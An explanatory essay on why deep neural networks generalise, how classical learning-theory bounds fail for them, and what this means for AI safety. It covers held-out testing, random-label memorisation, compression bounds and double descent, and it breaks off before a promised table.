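# Deep learning without a theory of why it generalises, and how much this matters for AI safety

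## What it means for a neural network to generalise

Deep learning trains computer systems called neural networks to do a task from examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer. These networks now translate, recognise speech, write software and hold conversations. To be useful, a network has to generalise, which means doing well on cases that were not among its examples. Networks generalise well, often much better than traditional statistics would predict, but it is an open question why. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an explanation is coming, but concede that "we have no unified scientific framework that explains why or how" the networks succeed.

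### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a long formula. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or an encoded stretch of text, and transforms them through layers of simple operations into other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters. A large network has billions of them, and their values are random before training, so the output is useless at first.

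Training needs a collection of examples, the training data, and a score for how wrong the network's outputs on them are, the loss. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every parameter, whether raising it slightly would push the loss up or down, and how steeply. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that helps:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

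Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, and ∇L for the list of slopes. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

For example, suppose a model with a single parameter w predicts y = w × x and has one training example, x = 2 and y = 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the model predicts 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the first step of the rule moves w to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. The second step moves w to 2.28, and the loss falls to about 2.07. After about a dozen steps, w is very close to 3 and the model fits its one example.

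Engineers train large networks with refinements of the same rule. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every parameter and every update during training. In their view, the obstacle to a theory is complexity, because so many parameters change at once and each affects how the others change.

### Training error and test error

A low loss on the training data is, by itself, little evidence that a network will generalise. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with two students who revise from old exam papers. One memorises every answer and would score 100% if the old questions came back, but may freeze at a new one. The other has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and scores about 90% on both old and new questions. In *NN Generalization*, an MIT lecture, Isola (2024) compares a model that only memorises to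 a filing cabinet, which stores every training example but is no help with a case that is not on file.

Researchers train a model on one part of their data and hold back the rest. The training error is the share of mistakes the model makes on the first part, and the test error is the share it makes on the held-back part. Researchers want to know the true error, which is the rate of mistakes over an endless supply of new cases from the same source. They can't measure it directly, so they use the test error as an estimate. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. A model that only memorises its training examples has zero training error but does no better than guessing on new cases, so its gap equals the error rate of guessing.

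A model with a large generalisation gap has overfitted, meaning it has fitted accidental features of its training examples along with the pattern. Isola demonstrates this by fitting curves to points taken from a cubic curve with some noise added. A polynomial of degree 20 fits the noise too, and swings far from the true curve.

Deep networks generalise even though most are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit the training data in many different ways, including ways that are useless on new data. Even more surprisingly, enlarging a network that already fits its training data perfectly often lowers its error on new data further, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*.

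Isola used a counting argument to test whether a large language model could be just a huge lookup table. He took random lists of 30 items from a vocabulary of ten and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, how many citrus fruits each list contained. It got five out of five right. A lookup table with that success rate would need an entry for practically every possible list. Isola puts this at 100 trillion entries, which is far too low, because ten choices for each of 30 items make 10³⁰ lists. Five trials are very few, but even if the model's real success rate were one in a hundred, the table would still need 10²⁸ entries, so the model cannot be looking up stored lists.

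### How developers build a language model

A language model goes through several rounds of training. In pretraining, the network processes a huge body of text and at each point assigns probabilities to the next word or fragment of a word. The loss is high wherever the network gave the actual continuation a low probability. Nobody has to label the data, since the correct continuation is already in the text. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any document but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

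Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as good answers people have written to typical requests. In reinforcement learning, the model has no fixed answer to copy, so it produces attempts that a person or a program scores. For example, a program might check whether code passes its tests, or a person might choose which of two replies they prefer. The update then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers tend to group these later stages together as post-training. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the international scientific report of that name, efforts to improve capabilities are increasingly concentrated in post-training.

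People use "generalise" more loosely for some stages of training than for others. A pretrained network that predicts unseen web text well has generalised in the textbook sense. A company that fine-tunes a model on several thousand honest answers, and hopes it will be honest in every later conversation and task, wants much broader generalisation from far less data.

### Three complaints in one sentence

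"Nobody understands neural networks" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

Saying that deep learning lacks a theory of generalisation can mean that nobody can explain why training produces networks that do well on new data. Of all the parameter settings that fit the training examples, gradient descent keeps finding ones that also work on new data. A general account of training would have to explain this, and it would have to cover the data as well as the networks. Simon and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning strategy can generalise on completely arbitrary data. Photographs and language must therefore have some property that suits the networks that learn them.

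It can also mean that nobody can tell what a particular trained network computes. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find this out by examining the network's internal parts. Simon and colleagues liken this work to biology and the theory of training to physics.

Or it can mean that nobody can predict what a network will do in an untested situation. In a sense this is the easiest gap to close, because one can run the network and see. But that comes too late for situations that first arise when something already depends on the outcome.

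Progress on one kind of prediction may not help much with another. The theory that Simon and colleagues have in mind would mostly predict coarse averages over a network's behaviour, and a network could match those averages while still making a bizarre mistake on a particular input. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes such mistakes as a known weakness of networks that generalise well on average, and quotes the Stanford statistician Andrea Montanari as saying that researchers are still far from a principled fix. Reading a network's internals would come closer to predicting individual outputs, at least if the reading were complete. For example, the toy model above multiplies by 3, so it will output 3,000 at x = 1,000. That output could still be wrong, because a single example at x = 2 cannot show that the real relation stays a straight line.

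### A guarantee that needs no theory of deep learning

A developer can estimate how often a network will make mistakes without understanding why it generalises. Suppose a finished network gets 8% of 10,000 fresh test cases wrong. If those cases were picked at random from the same source as the data the network will be used on, and none were used in building it, the developer can calculate how far the 8% is likely to be from the network's true error rate on that source.

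Each test case either produces a mistake or does not, so the test is like 10,000 tosses of a coin that comes up "mistake" with some unknown probability, the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory from 1963, limits how far the average of many independent tosses can stray from the underlying probability. Davenport and Romberg (2017), in *A first look at generalization*, apply it to a fixed model and n cases:

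P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n ) = √( 3.689 / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.0136

The measured error is thus within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error, with 95% confidence, so the developer can put the true error between 6.6% and 9.4%. The calculation uses nothing about the network, including its number of parameters and how it was trained, so it would hold equally well for the filing cabinet. The margin is, if anything, cautious. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* uses the usual bell-curve approximation and gets a margin of one percentage point for the same 10,000 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

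The guarantee holds only if the network is finished before the test. It doesn't cover training error, because training chose the parameters to suit those same examples. The margin must also be wider if it is to hold for several models at once on the same test set. For 20 models fixed beforehand, the 2 in the logarithm becomes 40 and the margin grows to about 1.8 points. If the developer looks at the first score, adjusts the model and tests again on the same cases, the simple formula no longer applies, because information about the test has leaked into the model. How much harm this does in practice is less clear, and according to the textbook, worst-case analyses may be too pessimistic. Older learning theory tried to extend the guarantee to every model that training might have picked, but for deep networks its limits were too loose to be useful.

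A held-out test also doesn't explain why a network generalises. It shows that the network did, but gives no reason to have expected this in advance. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, then a researcher at Google Brain, told Communications of the ACM that performance on held-out data is quite precise but "essentially silent" as an explanation.

### Where the guarantee stops

All of this applies only to cases from the same source as the test. Lecture slides from ML Foundations illustrate the distinction with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image classifiers. Since the photographs in its test set aren't special, a classifier that scores 83% on them should, at the very least, score between 82% and 84% on new photographs from the same source. The slides treat whether its performance carries over to pictures from elsewhere as a separate question.

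Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons. Even a perfect score on 10,000 new photographs, with a sound margin of error, would not show how well it labels cartoons. More photographs would not help, because two possible sets of correct labels could agree on every photograph and disagree on every cartoon, and no test on photographs could show which set the classifier had learned to match. Dive into Deep Learning therefore warns that once the source of the data shifts, nothing follows about generalisation without a further assumption. The assumption might be mild, for instance that cartoonists keep the ears and muzzles by which the classifier recognises the animals in photographs. But someone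 would still have to find out whether the classifier relies on ears and muzzles, which the test score does not show.

With language models it is hard even to say what the source is. People's requests change from year to year, partly in response to the models themselves, and some users try to make a model misbehave. A model that acts on a computer also changes the situation it has to deal with next. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Communications of the ACM that the mathematics of generalisation assumes samples from a fixed distribution, and that for real-world datasets in general "that's just not how things work". Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists poor transfer to the real world among the familiar complaints about standard tests. Even if the distribution stays fixed, 10,000 test cases without a failure cannot rule out failures much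 rarer than about one in 3,000.

### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether a theory of generalisation already exists or is near. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) takes the position in its title. Simon and colleagues cite it for the idea that networks have a built-in bias towards simple functions, which happen to be the ones that generalise. They think this idea captures something important but doesn't explain how training produces the bias, and they expect a mathematical theory of the training process to explain that. Roi Livni of Tel Aviv University was less hopeful in a Communications of the ACM article that draws on work up to 2021. He compared the search for such a hidden bias to looking for a needle in a haystack, and acknowledged that the needle might not be there.

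The other dispute is about how much the lack of a theory matters for safety. Simon and colleagues think it matters a good deal because regulators will struggle with a technology that nobody can clearly describe. Some go further and regard building powerful systems without a theory as a central danger. Others reply that engineers can make systems safe through testing and careful practice, as held-out tests already allow within limits, or that the serious risks come from elsewhere.

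A position on one of these disputes does not imply a position on the other. A researcher could expect a good theory within a few years and still doubt that it will help much with safety, if it predicts only average error on data from a familiar source. People deciding whether to release a system are usually more worried about unfamiliar situations.

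## Why the older theory of learning does not explain deep networks

Long before deep networks became successful, statistical learning theory set out conditions under which a model that fits its training data must also do well on new data. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the theory's dominance from the mid-1980s. Large networks violate its conditions and generalise anyway, and attempts to repair it have run into other problems. The strongest case that deep learning has no theory starts from these failures.

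### From one model to a whole class

The margin of error for a held-out test does not apply to the training error, because training chooses the model to fit the training data. Statistical learning theory addresses this by using a margin that holds for every model training could have chosen, and therefore for the one it does choose.

Theorists call this uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) define it in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. Take a class H of models, such as every parameter setting of one network design. Then ε is a uniform convergence bound if, with high probability over the draw of the training set,

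|true error of h − training error of h| ≤ ε  for every model h in H

For a class of N models, the formula for the held-out test applies with 2N in place of the 2, as it did for 20 models:

ε = √( ln(2N/0.05) / 2n )

The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models in the class, so it grows slowly as the class gets larger. With 10,000 examples, it is only about 3 percentage points even for a class of a million models. This leads to the theory's central claim, that if a class is small relative to the data, a model in it that fits the data will do well on new cases, because a small class is unlikely to contain a model that fits by luck.

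This guarantee does not help with a neural network. One image classifier in the experiments below has 1,649,402 parameters. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, the class contains about 2^(53 million) models, and with 50,000 training images the margin is about 1,900 percentage points. Since an error rate cannot exceed 100%, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

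Counting models is crude, because a huge number of parameter settings may give nearly the same outputs. Theorists therefore prefer to measure what a class can do with a set of data points. Suppose each point gets one of two labels, so that n points can have 2ⁿ different labellings. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way:

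VC(H) = max { n : for some n points, the models in H produce all 2ⁿ labellings }

For example, a straight line can separate three points in a plane into two classes in all eight possible ways, provided the points are not in a row. No set of four points can be separated in all sixteen ways, so the VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is 3.

The generalisation gap is then at most about √(VC(H)/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a common type of network with d layers of width h, Nagarajan and Kolter quote a bound that grows as dh/√n. With five layers of width 1,024 and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, dh/√n is about 21, or 2,100 percentage points.

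Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Flip a coin for each training input xᵢ and write down σᵢ = +1 or −1. Then find the model in the class whose outputs, also +1 or −1, agree best with the coins. Repeat this many times and average:

R(H) = average over coin flips of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

A single fixed model scores about 0 because it matches about half the coin flips. If the best model in a class typically matches 60% of the flips, the class scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A class that can match any sequence of flips scores 1. For problems with two labels, the gap is at most about R(H) plus a small term that shrinks as the data grow, so a score of 1 gives a vacuous bound, since the gap can never exceed 1.

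### Networks that memorise random labels

Theorists knew before 2016 that these bounds were far too loose for networks. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the problem back to work by Bartlett in 1996. Theorists could still hope that a better measure would show the networks to be simple, but *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) seriously weakened that hope.

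"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" compares standard image classifiers trained on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, with the same designs trained on altered copies of the data. Some copies had random labels on a share of the photographs, and one had random labels on all of them. Others had scrambled pixels, either in the same way for every photograph or differently for each. In another, random noise replaced the photographs. The training settings were the same for every copy.

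The networks fitted all of it. Zhang and colleagues also ran the random-label test on ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. These are their results for networks of the Inception type, without any of the usual measures against overfitting:

| Data | Labels | Correct on training images | Correct on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
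| CIFAR10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, and it can only guess the labels of new images. According to the LessWrong post, memorising took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as training on the true labels. When only some labels were random, the networks memorised those and still learned from the rest, so their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

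Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising takes few parameters. A two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can give any outputs on n inputs of d numbers each. The construction turns each input into a single number, sorts these numbers, and places a bend in the network's output just before each one. Setting the slope after each bend, from left to right, makes the output hit the next target without changing the earlier ones. For CIFAR10, in the cropped form they used, this takes about 102,000 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network.

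### Why the bounds become vacuous

The coin flips in the definition of Rademacher complexity are random labels, so the experiment comes close to measuring that quantity directly. The experiment used ten classes instead of the two in the definition, but Zhang and colleagues expect the same result with two. A set of networks that can fit every random labelling has a Rademacher complexity of about 1.

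The argument also works for any measure of complexity, as long as the bound is calculated from the network design, the training procedure and the number of images, but not from the labels. On random labels, the CIFAR10 network had a training error of zero and a test error of about 90%, so a valid bound on the gap between them must be at least 90 points. The bound is the same for the true labels, because the calculation doesn't use them, although the real gap is then only about 14 points. It therefore guarantees only that the error rate is no worse than guessing.

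Some theorists had studied uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model's errors can change when someone swaps a single training example. It too is independent of the labels, so it fails in the same way as VC dimension and Rademacher complexity.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the bounds still fail to account for generalisation if they count only the networks that gradient descent can reach. If those networks were few and simple, none of them could have fitted the random labels in the experiment, and the training error would have stayed high, but it fell almost to zero.

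A traditional remedy for an oversized class is regularisation, which discourages a model from using its full flexibility. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero during training, and dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as different crops. Removing weight decay and data augmentation lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR10 only from 89.05% to 85.75%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation helps but is unlikely to be the basic reason networks generalise.

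The ImageNet results give this conclusion weaker support. Accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80% when all regularisation was turned off. The LessWrong post is wrong to treat this 18-point loss as small, though 59.80% is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Restoring data augmentation alone raised accuracy to 72.95%, but augmentation arguably works more by adding information, such as that a cropped picture of a dog still shows a dog, than by shrinking the class of functions the network can learn.

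Regularisation didn't reliably stop memorisation either. The ImageNet network still fitted 91% of its random labels with both weight decay and dropout on. Weight decay did stop AlexNet, an older design, from fitting random labels on CIFAR10.

When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) republished the paper in Communications of the ACM, they called it *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*.

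### Bounds that use the trained network

The random-label experiment leaves room for bounds that depend on what training actually produced. *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, the sequel to the LessWrong post, describes the attempts that followed. Networks trained on true labels tended to have smaller weights than those trained on random ones. (Weights are the parameters that multiply a network's inputs and intermediate results.) They also had wider margins, meaning that the score for the correct class beat the runner-up by more. Theorists therefore proposed bounds of roughly this form:

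gap ≤ (size of the weights) / (margin × √n)

Such a bound could in principle be small for a network that has learned a pattern and large for one that has memorised noise. Zhang and colleagues had already found a reason for doubt in a much simpler model trained on MNIST. Preprocessing the images halved its test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but increased the size of its weights from about 220 to 390.

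Nagarajan and Kolter tested the new bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST. They varied the number of training images, n, and stopped training once the network classified 99% of them correctly by a wide margin. The test error fell as n^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the networks made about 63% fewer errors, but the bounds became almost five times as large. The bounds grew because they divide a measure of the weights' size by √n, and that measure grew faster than √n. A main component of the measure is the product, over all layers, of the most each layer can stretch its input, and this product rose roughly in proportion to n. The effect was strongest when the network updated its parameters after every image, and weaker when each update used a larger batch.

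A bound on generalisation error can be too large and still be informative if it rises and falls with the actual error, but in at least some ordinary training set-ups, the older theory's bounds moved in the opposite direction.

### A data set that a good model gets entirely wrong

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed cases in which no uniform convergence bound, however refined, can do better. The simplest case doesn't need a neural network.

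Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal points one way for the class +1 and the opposite way for the class −1. The noise is a very long list of random numbers unrelated to the class. The model starts with its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent, which amounts to multiplying each training input by its label and adding up the results. An input is then classified by whether the model's output is positive or negative.

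With the values Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the signal always contributes 4 to the output in the correct direction. The contribution of the noise depends on the input:

- For a training input, the weights contain a copy of that input's own noise. The match adds about 32 in the correct direction, for a total of 36.
- For a new input, the noise matches nothing in the weights. If there are a thousand noise numbers for every training example, it typically shifts the output by about 1 either way. The output stays near 4, so the model is almost always right.
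- For a training input with the sign of all its noise reversed, the stored copy counts against the correct answer. The output is 4 − 32 = −28 in the correct direction, so the model is wrong.

The model classifies nearly all new cases correctly, but it gets every case wrong when tested on the training set with its noise reversed.

The reversed data set is as probable as the original, because random noise is exactly as likely to come out one way as in its mirror image. Uniform convergence fails here because a uniform bound may exclude a small share of unlucky data sets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every model. Each model has its own bad data set, and every possible data set is the bad one for the model trained on its mirror image, so excluding all the bad sets would exclude every data set. At least one model's bad set must therefore remain. That model has a true error close to 0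 but an error of 100% on its bad set, and the bound has to cover the difference, which makes it nearly 100%.

Nagarajan and Kolter's proof covers only models that gradient descent actually produces, all of which have a low true error. Theorists usually improve a bound by excluding models that training would never choose, but that cannot help here because the proof already excludes them.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a real network with two layers and 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. The network did well on new points, and better with more training data. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these moved points wrong, even when there were 60,000 of them. Its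 boundary ran between the spheres in most places, but around each training point it bulged far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere.

### What the counterexample leaves open

Nagarajan and Kolter's proof applies to bounds that limit the difference between true error and training error in both directions. In their example, the model does worse on the chosen data set than on new data, which is harmless. A guarantee only has to rule out the opposite case, where a model does well in training and fails afterwards, and the proof does not cover bounds that work in that direction alone. However, Nagarajan and Kolter also showed that PAC-Bayes bounds, a family that theorists usually present as one-sided, fail in their setting. According to the sequel on LessWrong, later attempts at truly one-sided bounds have had little practical success.

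The result also doesn't cover networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, or approaches that don't rely on uniform convergence. A good bound may still exist for a simplified copy of a model. In the example with signal and noise, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with very few parameters, for which the older theory works well. Bounds based on compressing a network work similarly, but a guarantee for the copy doesn't by itself explain why the original generalises.

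The examples are also artificial. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that real networks resemble them, in that a simple overall pattern accounts for the networks' good performance while tiny irregularities around the training examples spoil the bounds. The spheres make this plausible but do not prove it.

### Measures that move when performance does not

A measure that gives no useful guarantee might still help researchers predict which of two networks will generalise better. Jiang and colleagues (2019) compared many such measures on a large scale in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, and Dziugaite and colleagues did so again in 2020. Zhang and Louis (2025) review this work in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*. They report that no single measure accounted for generalisation under every change to training, and that the comparisons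 often checked only whether a measure moved in the same direction as performance.

Zhang and Louis examined how much the measures changed with the training method. One of the most respected is the path norm, which is calculated by squaring every weight in a network, multiplying the squares along each route from input to output and adding the results. They calculated it for one network design on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. With a standard form of gradient descent, the path norm was around 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as the data grew. With Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each parameter, it was near 0.1 and both rose and fell as the data grew. When they cut Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the data grew. The test error barely differed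 between the three set-ups.

They then repeated the exercise more systematically, with two data sets, three network designs, seven learning rates, both forms of gradient descent, two rules for when to stop, and eight random starts for each combination. They compared pairs of networks whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other:

| Measure | Typical factor between networks with nearly equal test error |
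|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 (no change) |
| Path norm | About 3 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | About 4 |
| Product, over all layers, of the most each layer can stretch its input | About 10²⁸ |

The last of these is a main component of the bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter found to grow with the amount of training data. It is so unstable partly because it multiplies across dozens of layers, so modest differences in each layer compound. For the smallest design on CIFAR10, the factor was just under 40.

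One objection is that the training method affects which solution a network reaches, so a good measure should change with it. Zhang and Louis accept this for cases where the method changes the network's predictions. Equal test errors don't show whether the predictions have changed, because two networks can each misclassify 8% of images without misclassifying the same ones.

Zhang and Louis's mathematical result avoids this difficulty. Some networks rescale their internal signals so that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves every output the same. For these networks, they prove that raising the learning rate exponentially, with a matching adjustment to weight decay, makes the weights grow very large while the network computes exactly the same function at every step as it would have otherwise. In their experiments, measures based on the size of the weights rose by many orders of magnitude,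 so these measures cannot be tracking the cause of generalisation, at least in these networks.

A measure needs to be more than stable, since the number of parameters never changes and explains nothing. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was more stable than the path norm but gave almost identical values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, although CIFAR10 is much harder for networks. The measure that did best, which Louis had helped to develop, is based on the probability that a network with random parameters would fit the training data. It ranked the three data sets correctly and improved with more data much as the networks did. However, Zhang and Louis calculate it from an idealised, infinitely wide version of the network, so it cannot show how the choice of training method matters or how a network learns useful features from its data.

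### Were the bounds meant to explain anything?

A defender of the older theory could reply that its bounds are guarantees and were never meant as explanations. This is correct about the theorems, none of which the experiments have shown to be false. A VC bound has to hold for every possible source of data, including one that assigns labels at random, on which a large network does fail to generalise. The bound could be small for photographs only if it used some fact about photographs.

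The reply is weaker as history, because Zhang and Louis describe the classical theories as having had two intertwined aims, to give tight guarantees and to explain generalisation. The bounds also fail as guarantees for large networks. A developer who holds back 10,000 images for testing gets a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points, while the theory gives a bound of 90 points or more.

Dziugaite, who has worked on both generalisation bounds and measures, told Communications of the ACM that theories which ignore the details of the data "cannot explain deep learning in practice". In her view, a satisfactory theory would have to lie between such theories and a held-out test, which depends entirely on the data.

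Another theory may still succeed where the older one failed. A commenter on the first LessWrong post objected that theorists have largely given up on VC dimension as an explanation, and that newer approaches can reproduce some of the generalisation seen on simple data sets such as MNIST. The post's author replied that the target was the classical approach and called for much more research on theory, but doubted that the newer approaches had yet offered an insight comparable to the classical one. Zhang and colleagues also left the question open in 2016, concluding that researchers had "yet to discover a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple".

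## The view that a preference for simple solutions already explains it

Some researchers think theorists have relied on the wrong mathematics to explain generalisation. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity penalise a model for everything it could represent, but other results, some just as old, depend only on the function it learns. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University makes this case in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He responds to the title of the paper by Zhang and colleagues by writing that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did".

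Wilson holds that a model will generalise if it is flexible enough to fit almost anything but prefers simple functions among those that fit. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias, meaning that it favours some functions without ruling any out. Engineers have more often used hard biases, which do rule some functions out. A convolutional network, for example, is designed to treat a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Wilson argues that the best-known puzzles of deep learning also appear in much simpler models, where the cause is easy to see, though he doesn't claim that deep learning is fully understood.

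### A polynomial that can fit noise and still generalise

Isola's polynomial of degree 20 overfitted badly. Wilson uses one of degree 150 and adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ 2^j w_j²

Here w_j is the coefficient of x^j. The penalty doubles with each power, so a coefficient on x^150 adds about 10^45 times as much penalty as a constant term of the same size. The misfit is weighted so heavily that the model reduces the penalty only as far as it can while still fitting the data. If the points lie on a straight line, it fits them almost entirely with the lowest powers. If they follow a wavy curve, it uses higher powers as needed, and if they are pure noise, it still passes through every one. A degree-150 polynomial can fit any values at up to 151 points, so it is far too complex by the older measures.

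Wilson also compared a polynomial of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty on its coefficients that rises with the power. He fitted each to data from a quadratic, a degree-15 polynomial and a cosine wave, using between 10 and 100 training points and repeating each fit 100 times. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two in every case, although the fit used no information about how complicated the pattern was.

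Wilson uses the term benign overfitting for a model's ability to fit noise perfectly while generalising well on data with a real pattern. He points out that a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that here amounts to adding up infinitely many smooth bumps, reproduces the random-label results on CIFAR10. Those results include a steady decline in performance on new images as the share of altered labels grows.

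Calling a steady decline "benign" is generous, because other theorists reserve the word for models that fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible error. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, a sceptical blog post by a researcher in the field, summarises when this happens in linear models. Most of the variation in the data must lie in a few directions, which the model can estimate well, and the rest must be spread thinly enough that the noise in the labels adds little error. Whether overfitting is harmless therefore depends on the data as well as on the model's preference for simple solutions.

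### Double descent

According to the traditional account, error on new data falls as a model grows, then rises once the model starts to overfit. In double descent, it falls again after the model is large enough to fit all its training data. Work by Belkin and colleagues made the effect famous in 2019, but Wilson traces it back to at least 1989.

He reproduces it with a linear model in which every input feature is the correct answer plus random noise. To see the mechanism, suppose the model has one feature and one training example, in which the correct answer is 1 and the feature's value is 0.1. The only weight that fits is 10. In a new case where the answer is again 1 but the feature's value is 1.5, the model predicts 15.

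With a second feature, equal to 1.3 in the training example and 0.8 in the new case, infinitely many pairs of weights fit the example, including the old solution of 10 and 0. But gradient descent starting from zero can only add multiples of the training input, so it ends at a multiple of (0.1, 1.3). The multiple that fits is roughly (0.06, 0.76), which is also the fitting pair with the smallest sum of squared weights. It predicts about 0.70 for the new case, which is far better than 15.

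The larger model could still make the terrible prediction, but training no longer produces it. The data forced an extreme value when there was only one weight, whereas a model with more weights than examples can fit the data using many features, whose noise partly cancels. Wilson shows the same rise and second fall in error in an image network as its layers get wider. In both models he tracks the effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. It rises until the model can just fit the data, then falls along with the error.

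*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), a review, cites later work by Belkin and colleagues in which the curve can have any number of peaks, depending on how the data interact with the learning method's biases, so the second descent isn't a law. Although simple models show that the effect doesn't require a neural network, it could still have a different cause in one. A line of algebra shows which solution gradient descent will reach in the linear model, but nobody has a comparable rule for a large language model.

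### Charging a model for its description

The mathematics Wilson has in mind, like the older theory, uses a margin of error that holds for every model in a class. This requires dividing an allowance for failure, say 5%, among all the models. The older calculation gave every model an equal share, whereas this one gives simple models more.

Choose, before seeing the data, a way of writing every possible model as a string of bits, so that no model's string is the beginning of another's. A model with a description of L bits gets the share δ × 2^(−L) of the total allowance δ. With a code of this kind, the shares never add up to more than δ. For a single fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by ε or more at e^(−2nε²) at most. Setting this equal to the model's share and solving for ε gives

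true error ≤ training error + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for every model at once, including whichever one training picks. The number of other models that training might have picked doesn't appear in the bound.

With a million training examples and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 32,000 bits (four kilobytes) has an L ln 2 of about 22,181 and a ln(1/δ) of about 3. The square root of 22,184 / 2,000,000 is 0.105, so the gap is at most about 10.5 percentage points. Ten million parameters stored in raw form, at 32 bits each, take 320 million bits, which is ten thousand times as long. The square root is then a hundred times as large, about 10.5, or 1,050 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous. This is true of the raw network even though it might behave almost identically to a compressed copy for which the bound is informative. As a rule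 of thumb, the bound is informative only if the description takes fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example.

When labels are chosen at random from ten classes, each label contains 3.3 bits of information, so describing a network that has memorised them takes at least 3.3 bits per example. This makes the bound at least 107 points, however large the data set is. A network that has learned a real pattern may need far fewer bits. Zhang and colleagues had asked for a measure that separates the two cases, and Wilson thinks this one has been available for decades.

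PAC-Bayes bounds refine the idea by using the fact that a whole region of parameter settings often works about equally well, so the exact setting doesn't have to be specified. The bound applies to a random draw from a distribution Q of good settings, and it replaces L with KL(Q‖P), which measures in bits how far Q departs from a distribution P fixed before seeing the data. For example, a parameter that can lie anywhere within a sixteenth of its allowed range takes 4 bits to specify instead of 32.

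### What the bounds give for real networks

Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and others that, with 95% confidence, a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10. Random guessing would give an error of 90%.

Language models took longer. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the first informative bounds, for models with up to about 800 million parameters. These counted each document as one example, which left so few examples that the models had to be tiny when compressed, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead, which are words or fragments of words. They used a relative of Hoeffding's inequality that lets each token depend on the ones before it. They applied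 it to Meta's LLaMA2 models, with the parameters rounded to two bits each, and a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bounds limit how often the model's first guess at the next token is wrong. The last column is a rough calculation from the formula above, at exactly two bits per parameter:

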